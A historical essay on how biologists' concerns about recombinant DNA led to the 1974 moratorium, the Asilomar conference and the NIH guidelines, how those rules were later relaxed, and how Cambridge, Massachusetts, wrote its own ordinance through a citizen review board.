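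The research was moving faster than the committee. By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Boyer and Cohen to copy frog genes in bacteria. He had chosen frog DNA partly because it seemed unlikely to raise safety concerns. Berg learned of the collaboration only afterwards and was upset. Other scientists were writing to ask for plasmids, and according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned. "I was really shocked," he recalled. Giving up the experiment himself had not kept others from planning it, which gave him a reason to ask everyone else to stop too.

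Berg and six colleagues met at MIT on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. By the end of the day they had agreed to do so. Four more biologists, including Boyer and Cohen, signed the report, which the academy released at a press conference on 18 July. The signers asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting, which took place at Asilomar in February 1975.

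### The two types of experiment

Type 1 experiments would give bacteria new abilities to resist antibiotics or make toxins. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the signers asked colleagues not to build plasmids that might carry such genes into strains that lacked them, or that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics in ways not already found in nature. They feared that a harmless laboratory strain would pass a resistance gene to one that causes disease, and that a drug would no longer work against it. The exception for natural combinations makes sense, because a laboratory adds little danger by making what hospitals and sewers already contain.

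Type 2 experiments would join DNA from a tumour virus or other animal virus to a plasmid or to the DNA of another virus. SV40 normally multiplies only inside animal cells. Once attached to a plasmid, its genes could also multiply inside bacteria, and bacteria living in somebody's gut might keep copying them for years. Nobody knew whether the viral genes could get from there into human cells and cause cancer. Yi distinguishes two dangers in Mertz's original plan: bacteria that had acquired viral genes, and a virus that had acquired bacterial genes. Cohen and Boyer's experiment raised only the danger of altered bacteria.

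The signers also wanted scientists to think carefully before joining any animal DNA to a plasmid, but did not ask them to stop. The signers were probably influenced by Robert Huebner and George Todaro's 1969 theory that all vertebrates might carry inherited virus genes capable of causing cancer. If so, even DNA from a healthy animal might be dangerous.

The use of *E. coli* made both types more worrying. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain that researchers had taken from a patient in the 1920s and grown ever since. Many biologists believed it could no longer survive outside the laboratory. But Peterson reports that Berg's group had chosen K-12 because, unlike most *E. coli*, its cells can exchange genes with each other. For the feared accident to happen, K-12 only had to survive in the gut until it passed its plasmid to a bacterium better suited to living there.

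### Why the alarm started inside the field

Outsiders could hardly have raised this alarm, because they did not know about the experiments. Pollack heard about Mertz's plan from Mertz, and attendees at the Gordon Conference heard about Boyer's result before any journal published it. For the more than three years between Pollack's call and the academy's press conference, almost everyone in a position to object was a biologist.

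What they heard also suggested how harm could occur, through a known tumour virus, a bacterium that lives in people, and careless handling. Laboratories were careless. Fredrickson describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and drawing up cultures by mouth through a glass tube, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Zinder recalled in 1975 that most of the early researchers had very little training in microbiology. After the 1973 meeting, Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had been exposed, though nobody had fallen ill. Some of the exposure may have come from polio vaccine.

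Poor training made accidents more likely and made biochemists slow to see the danger. The warnings came from people like Pollack and Lewis, who worked with animal viruses and knew what could go wrong. By 1971 virologists and biochemists were attending the same courses and exchanging materials, so a virologist could hear about a biochemist's plan in time to object.

Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", meaning that there would be a disaster if one of the viruses in use turned out to cause human cancer. This one remark does not show how many biologists were thinking about the atomic bomb. The contaminated polio vaccine was a closer precedent, since a monkey virus had already spread unnoticed from cell cultures to the public.

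The field was also small enough that Pollack could phone Berg directly, and Berg could stop the experiment himself. Berg had discussed the ethics of such research in 1970 over dinner at Maxine Singer's house. In 1973 Singer co-chaired the Gordon Conference, signed its letter and proposed Berg as head of the committee. Berg then picked the other members. This network could act quickly, but it also let a few people who already shared a concern decide what to ask of the whole field.

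### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, offers a general explanation of why insiders might worry. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not rise steadily with knowledge of it. The people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain because they know how many judgments went into it. Committed users are less uncertain because they rely on the results without having seen how anyone got them. Uncertainty rises again among people who are further away and distrust the institutions involved, or favour a rival technology. The trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge.

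Lewis fits this pattern well. He had made the hybrid viruses and was unsure whether they were safe, while Watson, who wanted to use them, was impatient for samples. The scientists who asked for plasmids in 1973 and 1974 fit it less neatly, because they had not considered whether the experiments were safe, let alone become certain that they were. *Asilomar Returns* quotes Berg as saying that when you asked such a person about the risk, "he really hadn't thought about it at all".

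The first episode does not easily fit the certainty trough, in which people one step removed from the research doubt it least. Nobody was closer to the SV40 experiment than Berg and Mertz, yet Berg saw no real danger and Mertz had not seriously considered it until Pollack objected. Pollack was a step removed from the gene splicing, so he should have been among the least worried. But he was closer than they were to the study of animal viruses, so how well the trough describes the episode depends on which knowledge we measure distance from. Lahsen, who had interviewed and observed climate modellers, raised a similar difficulty in 2005. She found that producers and users of climate models were hard to tell apart, and that modellers sometimes noticed their models' faults less readily than some users did. Berg was likewise both producer and user, since he made recombinant DNA with a virus that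 other people understood better.

Distance cannot explain disagreements between close colleagues either. Some of Lewis's co-workers were unconcerned, though they handled similar viruses in the same institution. The trough explains the requests for plasmids better than it explains the origin of the alarm, which seems to have depended more on who knew about the hazard than on who had invented the technique.

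### What the public knew

Many Americans had probably come across the general idea of genetic engineering by 1971. The *New York Times* had responded to Shapiro and Beckwith's work with an article headed "Playing with Biological Fire", and Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* had popularised the idea of a runaway microbe. But newspaper readers had little chance to learn about plasmids. The organisers of the 1973 Asilomar meeting made no effort to invite the press, and its published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments. *A Controversy On Tape* describes a discussion limited to a circle of scientists until the Gordon Conference.

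Nobody seems to have polled the public about gene splicing in these years. The issue of *Science* that carried Singer and Söll's letter also had an editorial by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who concluded from a recent poll on attitudes to institutions that friends of science had no cause for "hysterical alarm". That poll measured confidence in science as a whole, which people can have without knowing about particular research. *Attitudes toward Genetic Modification Research* (Miller, 1982), an early academic analysis of opinion on the subject, came after years of public controversy, too late to show what people had thought before it.

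In early 1974, before the press conference, the share of Americans who had heard of recombinant DNA must have been very small. Agres reports in *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* that even in a 1980s poll for the drug company Novo Laboratories, 39% of American adults had not heard of genetic engineering, though companies were already selling medicines made with it. Some biologists were certainly more worried than the average citizen, but the evidence suggests that most citizens were unaware of the risk rather than calm about it.

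## How the biologists' alarm became rules, and how the rules were loosened

The 1974 letter had asked for a voluntary moratorium on two types of experiment and an international meeting to decide what should happen next. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium, although many were impatient to resume work. The meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the organisers, told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

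### The conference

Berg asked colleagues for suggestions but chose the participants himself. Fredrickson reports that Berg invited about 90 Americans and 60 people from 12 other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. A few came from companies such as Merck and General Electric, because the organisers expected industry to grow the new bacteria in the largest quantities. The 16 journalists who attended had promised to file no stories until the conference ended.

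The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda, and asked participants to play down the benefits of the research. This limited the discussion to the hazards raised in the 1974 letter. It excluded both the critics who wanted the public to take part and Mertz's belief that society should decide what to do with such discoveries.

Three working groups drafted proposals. Richard Novick's group dealt with plasmids, Donald Brown's with DNA from animals and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and Aaron Shatkin's with animal viruses. Novick's group, which had done the most work, sorted experiments into six classes, from those with hazards known to be insignificant to those that nobody should attempt for the time being.

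Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory and had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which members of Novick's group had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little such experience. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The conference was moving too quickly for most participants to take this in.

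Shatkin's group had not realised its report was due at the start of the conference, and wrote one on the Sunday night before it opened. The report recommended doing most virus experiments under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, whose own hybrid viruses had worried him since 1971, wrote a one-page dissent. He wanted these experiments to wait until biologists had safer vectors, the plasmids or viruses that carry a foreign gene into a cell. A day later the group issued an amended report that was somewhat closer to his position.

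### Matching containment to hazard

Much of the argument was about whether to lift the moratorium. Peterson quotes Berg as later recalling that the debate changed when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. People who disagreed about whether the research was safe could then argue about which experiments needed which precautions.

There were two kinds of precautions. Physical containment means rooms, equipment and working habits that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment means using bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, championed biological containment on the second day. That night, several specialists in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, stayed up late designing a safer version.

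The conference statement set out four levels of containment, from minimal to high. At the minimal level, people followed the ordinary rules of a hospital microbiology laboratory, such as not eating at the bench. Moderate containment required gloves, restricted access, air pressure lower than in the surrounding building, and weakened hosts and vectors. High containment added airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. Some experiments were too dangerous to do even in the best facilities then available.

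On the third evening, lawyers explained what might happen if the scientists did not regulate themselves. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how an injured person could sue them, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over their laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish what they had begun. The organisers spent the night writing a statement and handed out copies in the morning.

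Berg had hoped to reach agreement without formal votes. Brenner forced one by asking for reactions to the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. They disagreed much more over the details, and Berg called the final vote as the lunch bell rang. Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted no, among them Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg.

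The vote shows that most participants preferred this compromise to the alternatives, which included a longer moratorium and rules written by outsiders. It is weaker evidence that they agreed about the risks, because they had argued about them until the last hour and had not seen the amended statement in writing.

### The guidelines of June 1976

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the conference statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. It then had to turn a few pages of principles into detailed instructions. In mid-1975 the committee approved a draft at a meeting that several of its more cautious members missed. Many biologists thought the draft was weaker than the conference statement. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. The committee tightened the draft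 in December.

DeWitt Stetten, the chairman, telephoned Fredrickson, by then director of the NIH, to report that the rules were ready. Fredrickson said he wanted a public hearing first. The law did not require one for guidelines addressed to the agency's own grantees, and many scientists resented the delay. The hearing took place in February 1976, and Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June.

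In announcing its guidelines, the NIH (1976) acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement. They bound the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors, about 25,000 of whom were to receive copies. Other federal agencies soon applied the guidelines to research they funded. Companies spending their own money could ignore them, though most chose to comply.

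Maxine Singer, who had co-chaired the 1973 Gordon Conference and helped to organise Asilomar, explained the scheme to other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). For the time being, scientists could not clone DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms, deliberately clone genes for powerful toxins such as botulinum, or release any organism containing recombinant DNA into the environment. For any other experiment, they had to look up the required levels of physical and biological containment and meet both.

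The physical containment levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant standard microbiological practice, and P2 added special equipment such as safety cabinets for some procedures. In a P3 laboratory, air flowed inwards to keep organisms from drifting out. In P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, inside an isolated facility.

The biological levels for *E. coli*, from EK1 to EK3, described the bacterium and its vector together. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with a standard vector. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium, the vector or both until no more than one in 100 million bacteria could preserve a marker gene on the vector outside special laboratory conditions. If accidents each released a million such bacteria, there would be at most one survivor per hundred accidents on average. EK3 required the same safety, confirmed by tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

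The national advisory committee proposed changes to the rules and evaluated weakened strains, which the NIH director then certified. Each institution also had to set up a local biohazard committee, which checked that laboratories had the right facilities. The scientist, and then the NIH, judged the hazard of an experiment. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that American scientists did not want local colleagues second-guessing their plans. This preference caused delays, because scientists needed prior approval from the NIH for every change to a project.

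### One experiment under successive rules

Suppose a biologist wants to clone random pieces of monkey DNA in K-12. She cuts up all the monkey's DNA, splices the pieces into plasmids and puts the plasmids into the bacteria. Each bacterium may receive a different fragment, and at first she does not know which genes any fragment carries. Biologists called this a shotgun experiment.

The Asilomar statement put DNA from primates under moderate containment. The 1976 guidelines made shotgun experiments with primate DNA the most restricted kind, because primate genes were thought more likely to have harmful effects in people and primate tissues might harbour viruses that could infect humans. These experiments required either P3 physical containment with EK3 biological containment, or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for certification, so in practice a biologist needed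 one of the few P4 laboratories in the country.

She could work under looser rules by reducing the uncertainty about the DNA she was using. DNA from a monkey embryo, which was less likely to contain viruses, needed only P3 and EK2. Once she had isolated a clone, a population of bacteria all carrying the same fragment, and shown rigorously that it contained no harmful genes, she could continue under P2 and EK1.

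The NIH lowered the required containment levels for most types of experiment in December 1978. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the later steps. In January 1980 the agency reduced physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of recombinant DNA studies. Many scientists working with K-12 then had to notify only their local committee, not the NIH. The agency relaxed containment again that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines. The monkey experiment, which had required a maximum-security laboratory five years earlier, no longer needed special containment under the federal rules.

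### What the risk studies found

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review the evidence on the critical question of whether K-12 could become dangerous. According to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. After half a century in laboratories, K-12 had lost much of what a bacterium needs to colonise a gut, and one added gene would not restore it.

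Viruses, which had worried Pollack in 1971, remained a concern. In January 1978 the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization held a workshop on them at Ascot, in England. The virologists there concluded that viral DNA cloned in K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. Like the participants at Falmouth, they mostly inferred this from what specialists already knew.

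Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested directly whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents but does not seem to infect people. Mice catch polyoma easily, so they were good animals for the test. The team put the virus's DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

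Opponents sued to block the experiment in May 1977, and the NIH defended it in court until a judge refused an injunction in March 1978. The team published its results in 1979, after the first major loosening of the rules but before K-12 became exempt. The results were reassuring about the hazard that had started the controversy, but they covered only one virus in one kind of animal and could not rule out other dangers, such as a cloned toxin gene.

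Much of the evidence about K-12 was older than the Falmouth meeting. Anderson and Smith had shown some of it at Asilomar, and Novick's working group had calculated how unlikely the strain was to spread genes in the gut. Fredrickson thinks that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted more specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely a K-12 epidemic was. The rules therefore changed partly because of new evidence and partly because people who already knew the older evidence gained influence.

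### The campaign against federal bills

The guidelines did not cover private companies, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could extend them to all research. Members of Congress had already begun drafting bills. Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone, while Fredrickson counts 12 over the two-year Congress. Some would have imposed a total moratorium pending a risk assessment, and others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill in April 1977 and then rewrote it. For a time, biology seemed likely to get its own regulatory commission, like the ones for atomic energy.

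In February 1977 the NIH invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including its heavy penalties. Fredrickson says their remaining indifference vanished within weeks. Scientists and their societies appealed to Congress. Signers of the 1974 letter now thought their fear of K-12 spreading new genes had been premature and the rush to pass a law was unwarranted. Norton Zinder, who had urged the moratorium in 1974, persuaded the governor of New York to veto a restrictive state bill.

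Neither of the two main federal bills reached a vote by the full House or Senate. Kennedy's bill cleared its committee in July 1977, but he put off further action in September. The House bill, H.R. 11192, stalled after clearing two committees in the spring of 1978. A milder bill in 1980, which would only have required private researchers to report their work, also failed.

There were reasons besides lobbying. Members of Congress disagreed on many provisions, and people outside Congress were divided over whether a federal law should stop cities and states from passing stricter ones. In Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, the journalist Victor McElheny, who attended the 1975 conference, also blames hostility between two House chairmen. The Falmouth conclusion gave scientists a strong argument at a convenient moment. The scientists who knew the evidence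 would also have had to obey the law, so we cannot tell how far Congress was responding to the evidence and how far to the people presenting it.

### Who could change the rules, and how fast

The 1976 guidelines were supposed to change as knowledge grew, and the NIH had promised to review them at least once a year. But they contained no procedure for revision. Fredrickson writes that they needed revising within six months but stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years.

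The advisory committee began work on a new version in January 1977. The NIH published a proposal in September, held a hearing in December, consulted more specialists and published a second proposal in July 1978. It filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The agency mailed it to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and took part in another hearing in September. The new rules came out on 22 December and took effect on 2 January 1979.

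From then on, anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before the advisory committee met to discuss it in public and vote on a recommendation. The NIH director made the final decision on each proposal until June 1981, when the job passed to the head of one of the agency's institutes. Under this procedure the guidelines changed 13 times between April 1979 and August 1982, about once every three months.

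The committee also changed. In 1976 it had 14 members besides its executive secretary. Eight of them had attended the Asilomar conference, based on a comparison of Singer's list with the conference participants. The 1978 revision expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or occupational health. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, rather than the NIH director, now appointed the members. Local committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

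Scientists still made most of the important proposals. The exemption of K-12 began with a letter from representatives of the local committees that applied the rules. In April 1981 the advisory committee considered a proposal from Baltimore and Allan Campbell of Stanford to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to run Asilomar, and Campbell had attended the conference.

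The committee set up a working group, which rejected voluntary rules. After several more drafts, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version by Susan Gottesman, the working group's chair. Her version simplified the guidelines but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Caution that followed the evidence, or a profession that released itself?

On a favourable reading, scientists set strict rules while they knew little about the hazards and relaxed them as they learned more. Singer's summary shows that this was the plan from the beginning. Because the hazards were conjectural, containment should start high and come down only when substantial information justified it. The record mostly fits this reading, since the reviews of 1977 and 1978 came before the first general loosening, and the polyoma results came before the larger steps of 1980 and 1981. Talbot,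 an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without anyone demonstrating a hazard. Many of those clones had been made under containment, so the absence of accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, but by then it would have been hard to justify requiring P4 laboratories for monkey DNA.

The critical reading is that molecular biologists regulated themselves mainly to keep others from regulating them. They chose the participants and the subjects at Asilomar, and the agency that enforced the rules also funded their work. They then lobbied against laws they could not control and dismantled their own rules once the political danger had passed. *The Biology Business* (Cook, 1982) cites the science journalism scholar Rae Goodell's view that lobbying and uncritical press coverage helped to lift the restrictions. Cook also describes pressure from foreign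 competition, which has no bearing on whether K-12 is dangerous. American biologists complained that colleagues in countries with looser rules were getting ahead, and companies could move their laboratories abroad.

The two readings make different predictions about what scientists would do when caution slowed their work and there was no new evidence. In 1975 biologists protested when the advisory committee drafted weaker rules, and the committee tightened them, even though this slowed the biologists' own research. In 1982 the committee voted against making the rules voluntary, though by then it included people from outside biology. A profession interested only in freeing itself would probably have acted differently both times. However, the main revisions after January 1979 all loosened the rules. The evidence supported loosening them, so we cannot know whether the committee would have tightened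 them as readily if the mice had fallen ill.

The evidence therefore gives good support to loosening the rules for K-12, but the critical reading better explains why the questions were so narrow. The scientists who controlled the process asked whether an organism might escape and make people ill, and they answered that fairly well. They did not ask who should own the products or whether anyone should alter human genes. Biological weapons, which the organisers had kept off the Asilomar agenda, came up again in June 1982. The advisory committee declined to write a ban into the guidelines because it reasoned that the 1972 international convention already covered such weapons.

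Several participants came to regret different parts of what they had done. At the first Asilomar meeting, in 1973, Watson rejected Francis Black's argument for accepting a few deaths because he thought the people who died might have no connection with the research. He signed the 1974 letter, but by the second day of the 1975 conference he was calling for an end to the moratorium, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. McElheny reports that Watson and Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could measure might bring the police into the laboratory. Watson still did not know whether the experiments were safe, but he had come to think that restrictions based on a guess about the risk were worse than the risk.

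Fredrickson wished that the NIH had consulted more specialists in infection and given itself a way to revise the rules from the start. He thought that the whole affair might one day look like a "social aberration", but he did not regret the pause. He wrote that scientists must again respond first with a pause when they face a risk they cannot yet estimate. According to Grace, Berg has said that one of Asilomar's most important results was that it encouraged better laboratory safety. That would have been worthwhile even if recombinant DNA had never posed any danger.

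## How the public claimed a say in gene-splicing rules

On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines, Maxine Singer took a copy to city hall in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council was holding a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build for recombinant DNA research. Scientists had written most of the guidelines, with almost no involvement from the people who lived near the laboratories.

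Ann Arbor argued about this before Cambridge did. That spring the University of Michigan had held a two-day forum there with a steady audience of more than 600, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977). But the university kept the decision, and its faculty committees approved the research almost unanimously, whereas the city of Cambridge wrote its own rules.

### How a laboratory became the city's business

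Harvard planned to convert part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 facility, the second strictest of the four levels of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how little the public heard about it. In February 1976 the university placed a short classified advertisement for a public meeting. The notice mentioned animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA, and few people came.

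The first objections came from Harvard's own biologists. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the laboratory went ahead, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch something. Some of the objectors were close to Science for the People, a left-wing group that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War. Its Boston chapter had written to the Asilomar participants in 1975 to demand public participation. In spring 1976, members at MIT surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others, and drew attention to poor safety training and the lack of clean places to eat. These workers would probably have been the first exposed to an escaped organism, but Asilomar's organisers had invited mainly leading molecular biologists.

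Worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to a meeting of the Harvard committee reviewing the plan. On 8 June the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly newspaper, ran a cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard", which a secretary passed to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He had been fighting Harvard for years, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to ease the parking shortage. He also had more personal reasons to care, since he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work in Cambridge. His voters in industrial East Cambridge had also long complained that nobody considered their health when deciding where to put factories.

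The city's claim to a say began with experts, as the 1974 moratorium had, because Ackermann and the *Phoenix* learned of the plan through scientists who disagreed with their colleagues. But by 1976 most leading biologists thought the guidelines were cautious enough, so the dissenters needed allies outside the field.

### The hearing and the moratorium

Vellucci told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. He then asked whether they could guarantee that there was no risk at all. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist whose research was at stake, replied that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. A councillor, David Clem, asked what Ptashne would do if he did produce one. Ptashne said this was extremely unlikely and the risk was smaller than that of crossing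 the street. Clem told him he had not answered the question. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), which draws on recordings of the hearing, also includes Clem's explanation of how he decided. He realised early on that he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had come about.

The scientists were less convincing on that subject. Clem told Singer that people with a vested interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, compared the guidelines to safety rules for tobacco written by the tobacco industry. Singer had urged caution since 1973 and was surprised that people now counted her among the unconcerned. Vellucci reasoned that if Nobel Prize winners disagreed, a layman had to decide, and he would side with the doubters.

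Clem's approach made sense for someone who could not judge the evidence. When people with a stake in a conclusion help reach it, that is a reason to check the conclusion, though it does not make it wrong. Vellucci's rule is harder to defend, because almost any new technology has some expert critics, and a city that always sided with them would forbid most new technologies.

Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA work in the city. Ptashne protested that the ban would stop nearly every experiment in his department, including many that nobody thought dangerous. On 7 July the council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained that the moratorium spared the supposedly safer experiments, which many scientists considered just as dangerous and which continued without physical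 barriers.

The council later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months. Daniel Hayes, by then chair of the city's review board, told Strike that the board and the university scientists had already agreed to the extension (*Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). In January 1977 Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30. The delay lasted seven months in all. The last extension did not hold up Harvard, whose laboratory was unfinished, but MIT had P3 rooms ready to use.

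### Nine residents

The council had also voted to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and left the choice of members to the city manager, James Sullivan. Some people urged him to balance supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens. Sullivan (1976) rejected this because the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, which others wanted, because a dispute among scientists had brought the issue to the city and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

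He appointed nine residents, none of them a research scientist. The health commissioner, Francis Comunale, was to chair the group. The others were an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor named Hayes, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, the associate director of a programme in urban, social and environmental policy at Tufts University. Comunale gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and Hayes took over as chairman. At least one of the remaining eight had a prior leaning, since Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People.

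The board worked much like a jury. Over about four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, ranging from NIH officials to laboratory technicians, and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Krimsky later wrote that the members had noticed how often scientists supported their assurances with analogies, evolutionary theory or extrapolation from a few results. This criticism was fair at the time, because the Falmouth meeting on the safety of K-12 was still months away and the polyoma experiment in mice had not begun.

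The board reported unanimously that P3 research could go ahead with some extra precautions. George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research, praised the board's sober judgment. So did Matthew Meselson, the biochemist who had debated Wald in a Cambridge church, although he told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that one of the precautions went further than necessary. Acceptance by people who wanted opposite outcomes is better evidence that the procedure was legitimate than obedience would have been.

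The council passed the ordinance on 7 February 1977 by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for it only after his own proposal for a complete ban had failed, and he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The text of City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) differs from the national guidelines of 1976 in several ways:

| | National guidelines | Cambridge ordinance |
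|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Laboratories with federal funding | Everyone working in the city |
| Biological containment at P3 | Depended on the experiment | At least EK2 |
| Experiments needing more than P3 with EK2 | Allowed with stricter containment | Forbidden |
| If the NIH lowered containment for an experiment | The lower level applied | The city's biohazards committee had to approve it |
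| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Each institution's biohazards committee also had to include a technician and a community member with no ties to the institution. Laboratories had to check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines and report any unusual illness. The buildings had to be free of rodents and insects, which was a problem for Harvard, where Wald had said the ants in the Biological Laboratories were impossible to get rid of.

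A biologist could not legally clone random pieces of monkey DNA in K-12 in Cambridge, because the 1976 guidelines required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. David Baltimore complained to the provost of MIT that the city had banned experiments the NIH allowed. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delays, took some of his gene cloning to Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological warfare. In Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, workers in a Harvard laboratory say that the moratorium kept them from pursuing a discovery that a University of California group made in the spring of 1977.

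Harvard responded by lobbying Congress for a law that would override local rules. It wanted uniform national standards, but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened the override. The dispute over the override helped stall the federal bills of 1977 and 1978. By the time the plans for the P3 laboratory were ready, the NIH had relaxed its rules, and the historian Matthew Cobb told Distillations that the space became offices.

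### Did strict rules attract an industry?

Cambridge now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance helped create it. In their account, the most restrictive biosafety rules in the United States unexpectedly made the city a good place to do business, and so anchored the industry there.

The early companies' decisions support part of this. Biogen, founded in 1978 by an international group of scientists, was the first biotechnology company to choose Cambridge. One of its investors warned in 1980 that the city's biohazards committee would limit the company's work. A Biogen executive in Geneva acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the country, but he thought the city had already been through its dispute, whereas nobody knew what the neighbouring towns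 would do.

The Genetics Institute, which Ptashne founded, first tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, which borders Cambridge and had no rules on recombinant DNA. About 200 residents came to a meeting in early 1981. Ptashne had said he would swallow anything his laboratory made, but a local alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel about something that had frightened scientists five years earlier. The city seemed ready to ban the work, so the company went to Boston, where hundreds of residents of another neighbourhood came to question it. It opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

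The alderman's question suggests that the public still remembered the biologists' alarm when most biologists were no longer worried. Robert Neer, who chaired the Cambridge biohazards committee, recalls in Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' pause as a sign that something must be wrong.

Settled rules also helped companies to borrow. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices, and venture capitalists wanted to pay for research, not buildings, so companies needed bank loans. Banks worried that neighbours might block a half-finished factory. Scheffler found that lenders and landlords asked the city's committee for proof that a company had gone through the approval process. He thinks this is why local rules kept multiplying as fear of the research declined. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had such rules, and the Massachusetts Biotechnology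 Council, an industry group, was among those promoting them.

But the ordinance is only a secondary explanation for the industry's growth in Cambridge. Biogen's American advisers insisted on a site near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. The San Francisco area also became a leading centre of the industry, although Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of neighbouring Berkeley for similar reasons. A cluster could therefore grow without strict local rules, and both areas had great research universities.

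The supply of capital is a weaker rival explanation, because investors could have backed the same scientists in Somerville. Cheap land and the city's need for money probably mattered more. Cambridge had cleared a large site for a NASA centre that never came, and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes made it eager for commercial development. The Genetics Institute's chief executive said Vellucci warned him before a public hearing that he would "roast" him, but privately wanted the company to come.

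The best evidence for Feldman and Lowe's claim comes from comparing Cambridge with its neighbours. Somerville was also close to Harvard, but the Genetics Institute left because the city had no settled policy. Cambridge's ordinance therefore helps to explain why companies chose it over neighbouring towns. It explains much less about why they came to the Boston area, or why they stayed in Cambridge once dozens of other towns had copied its rules.

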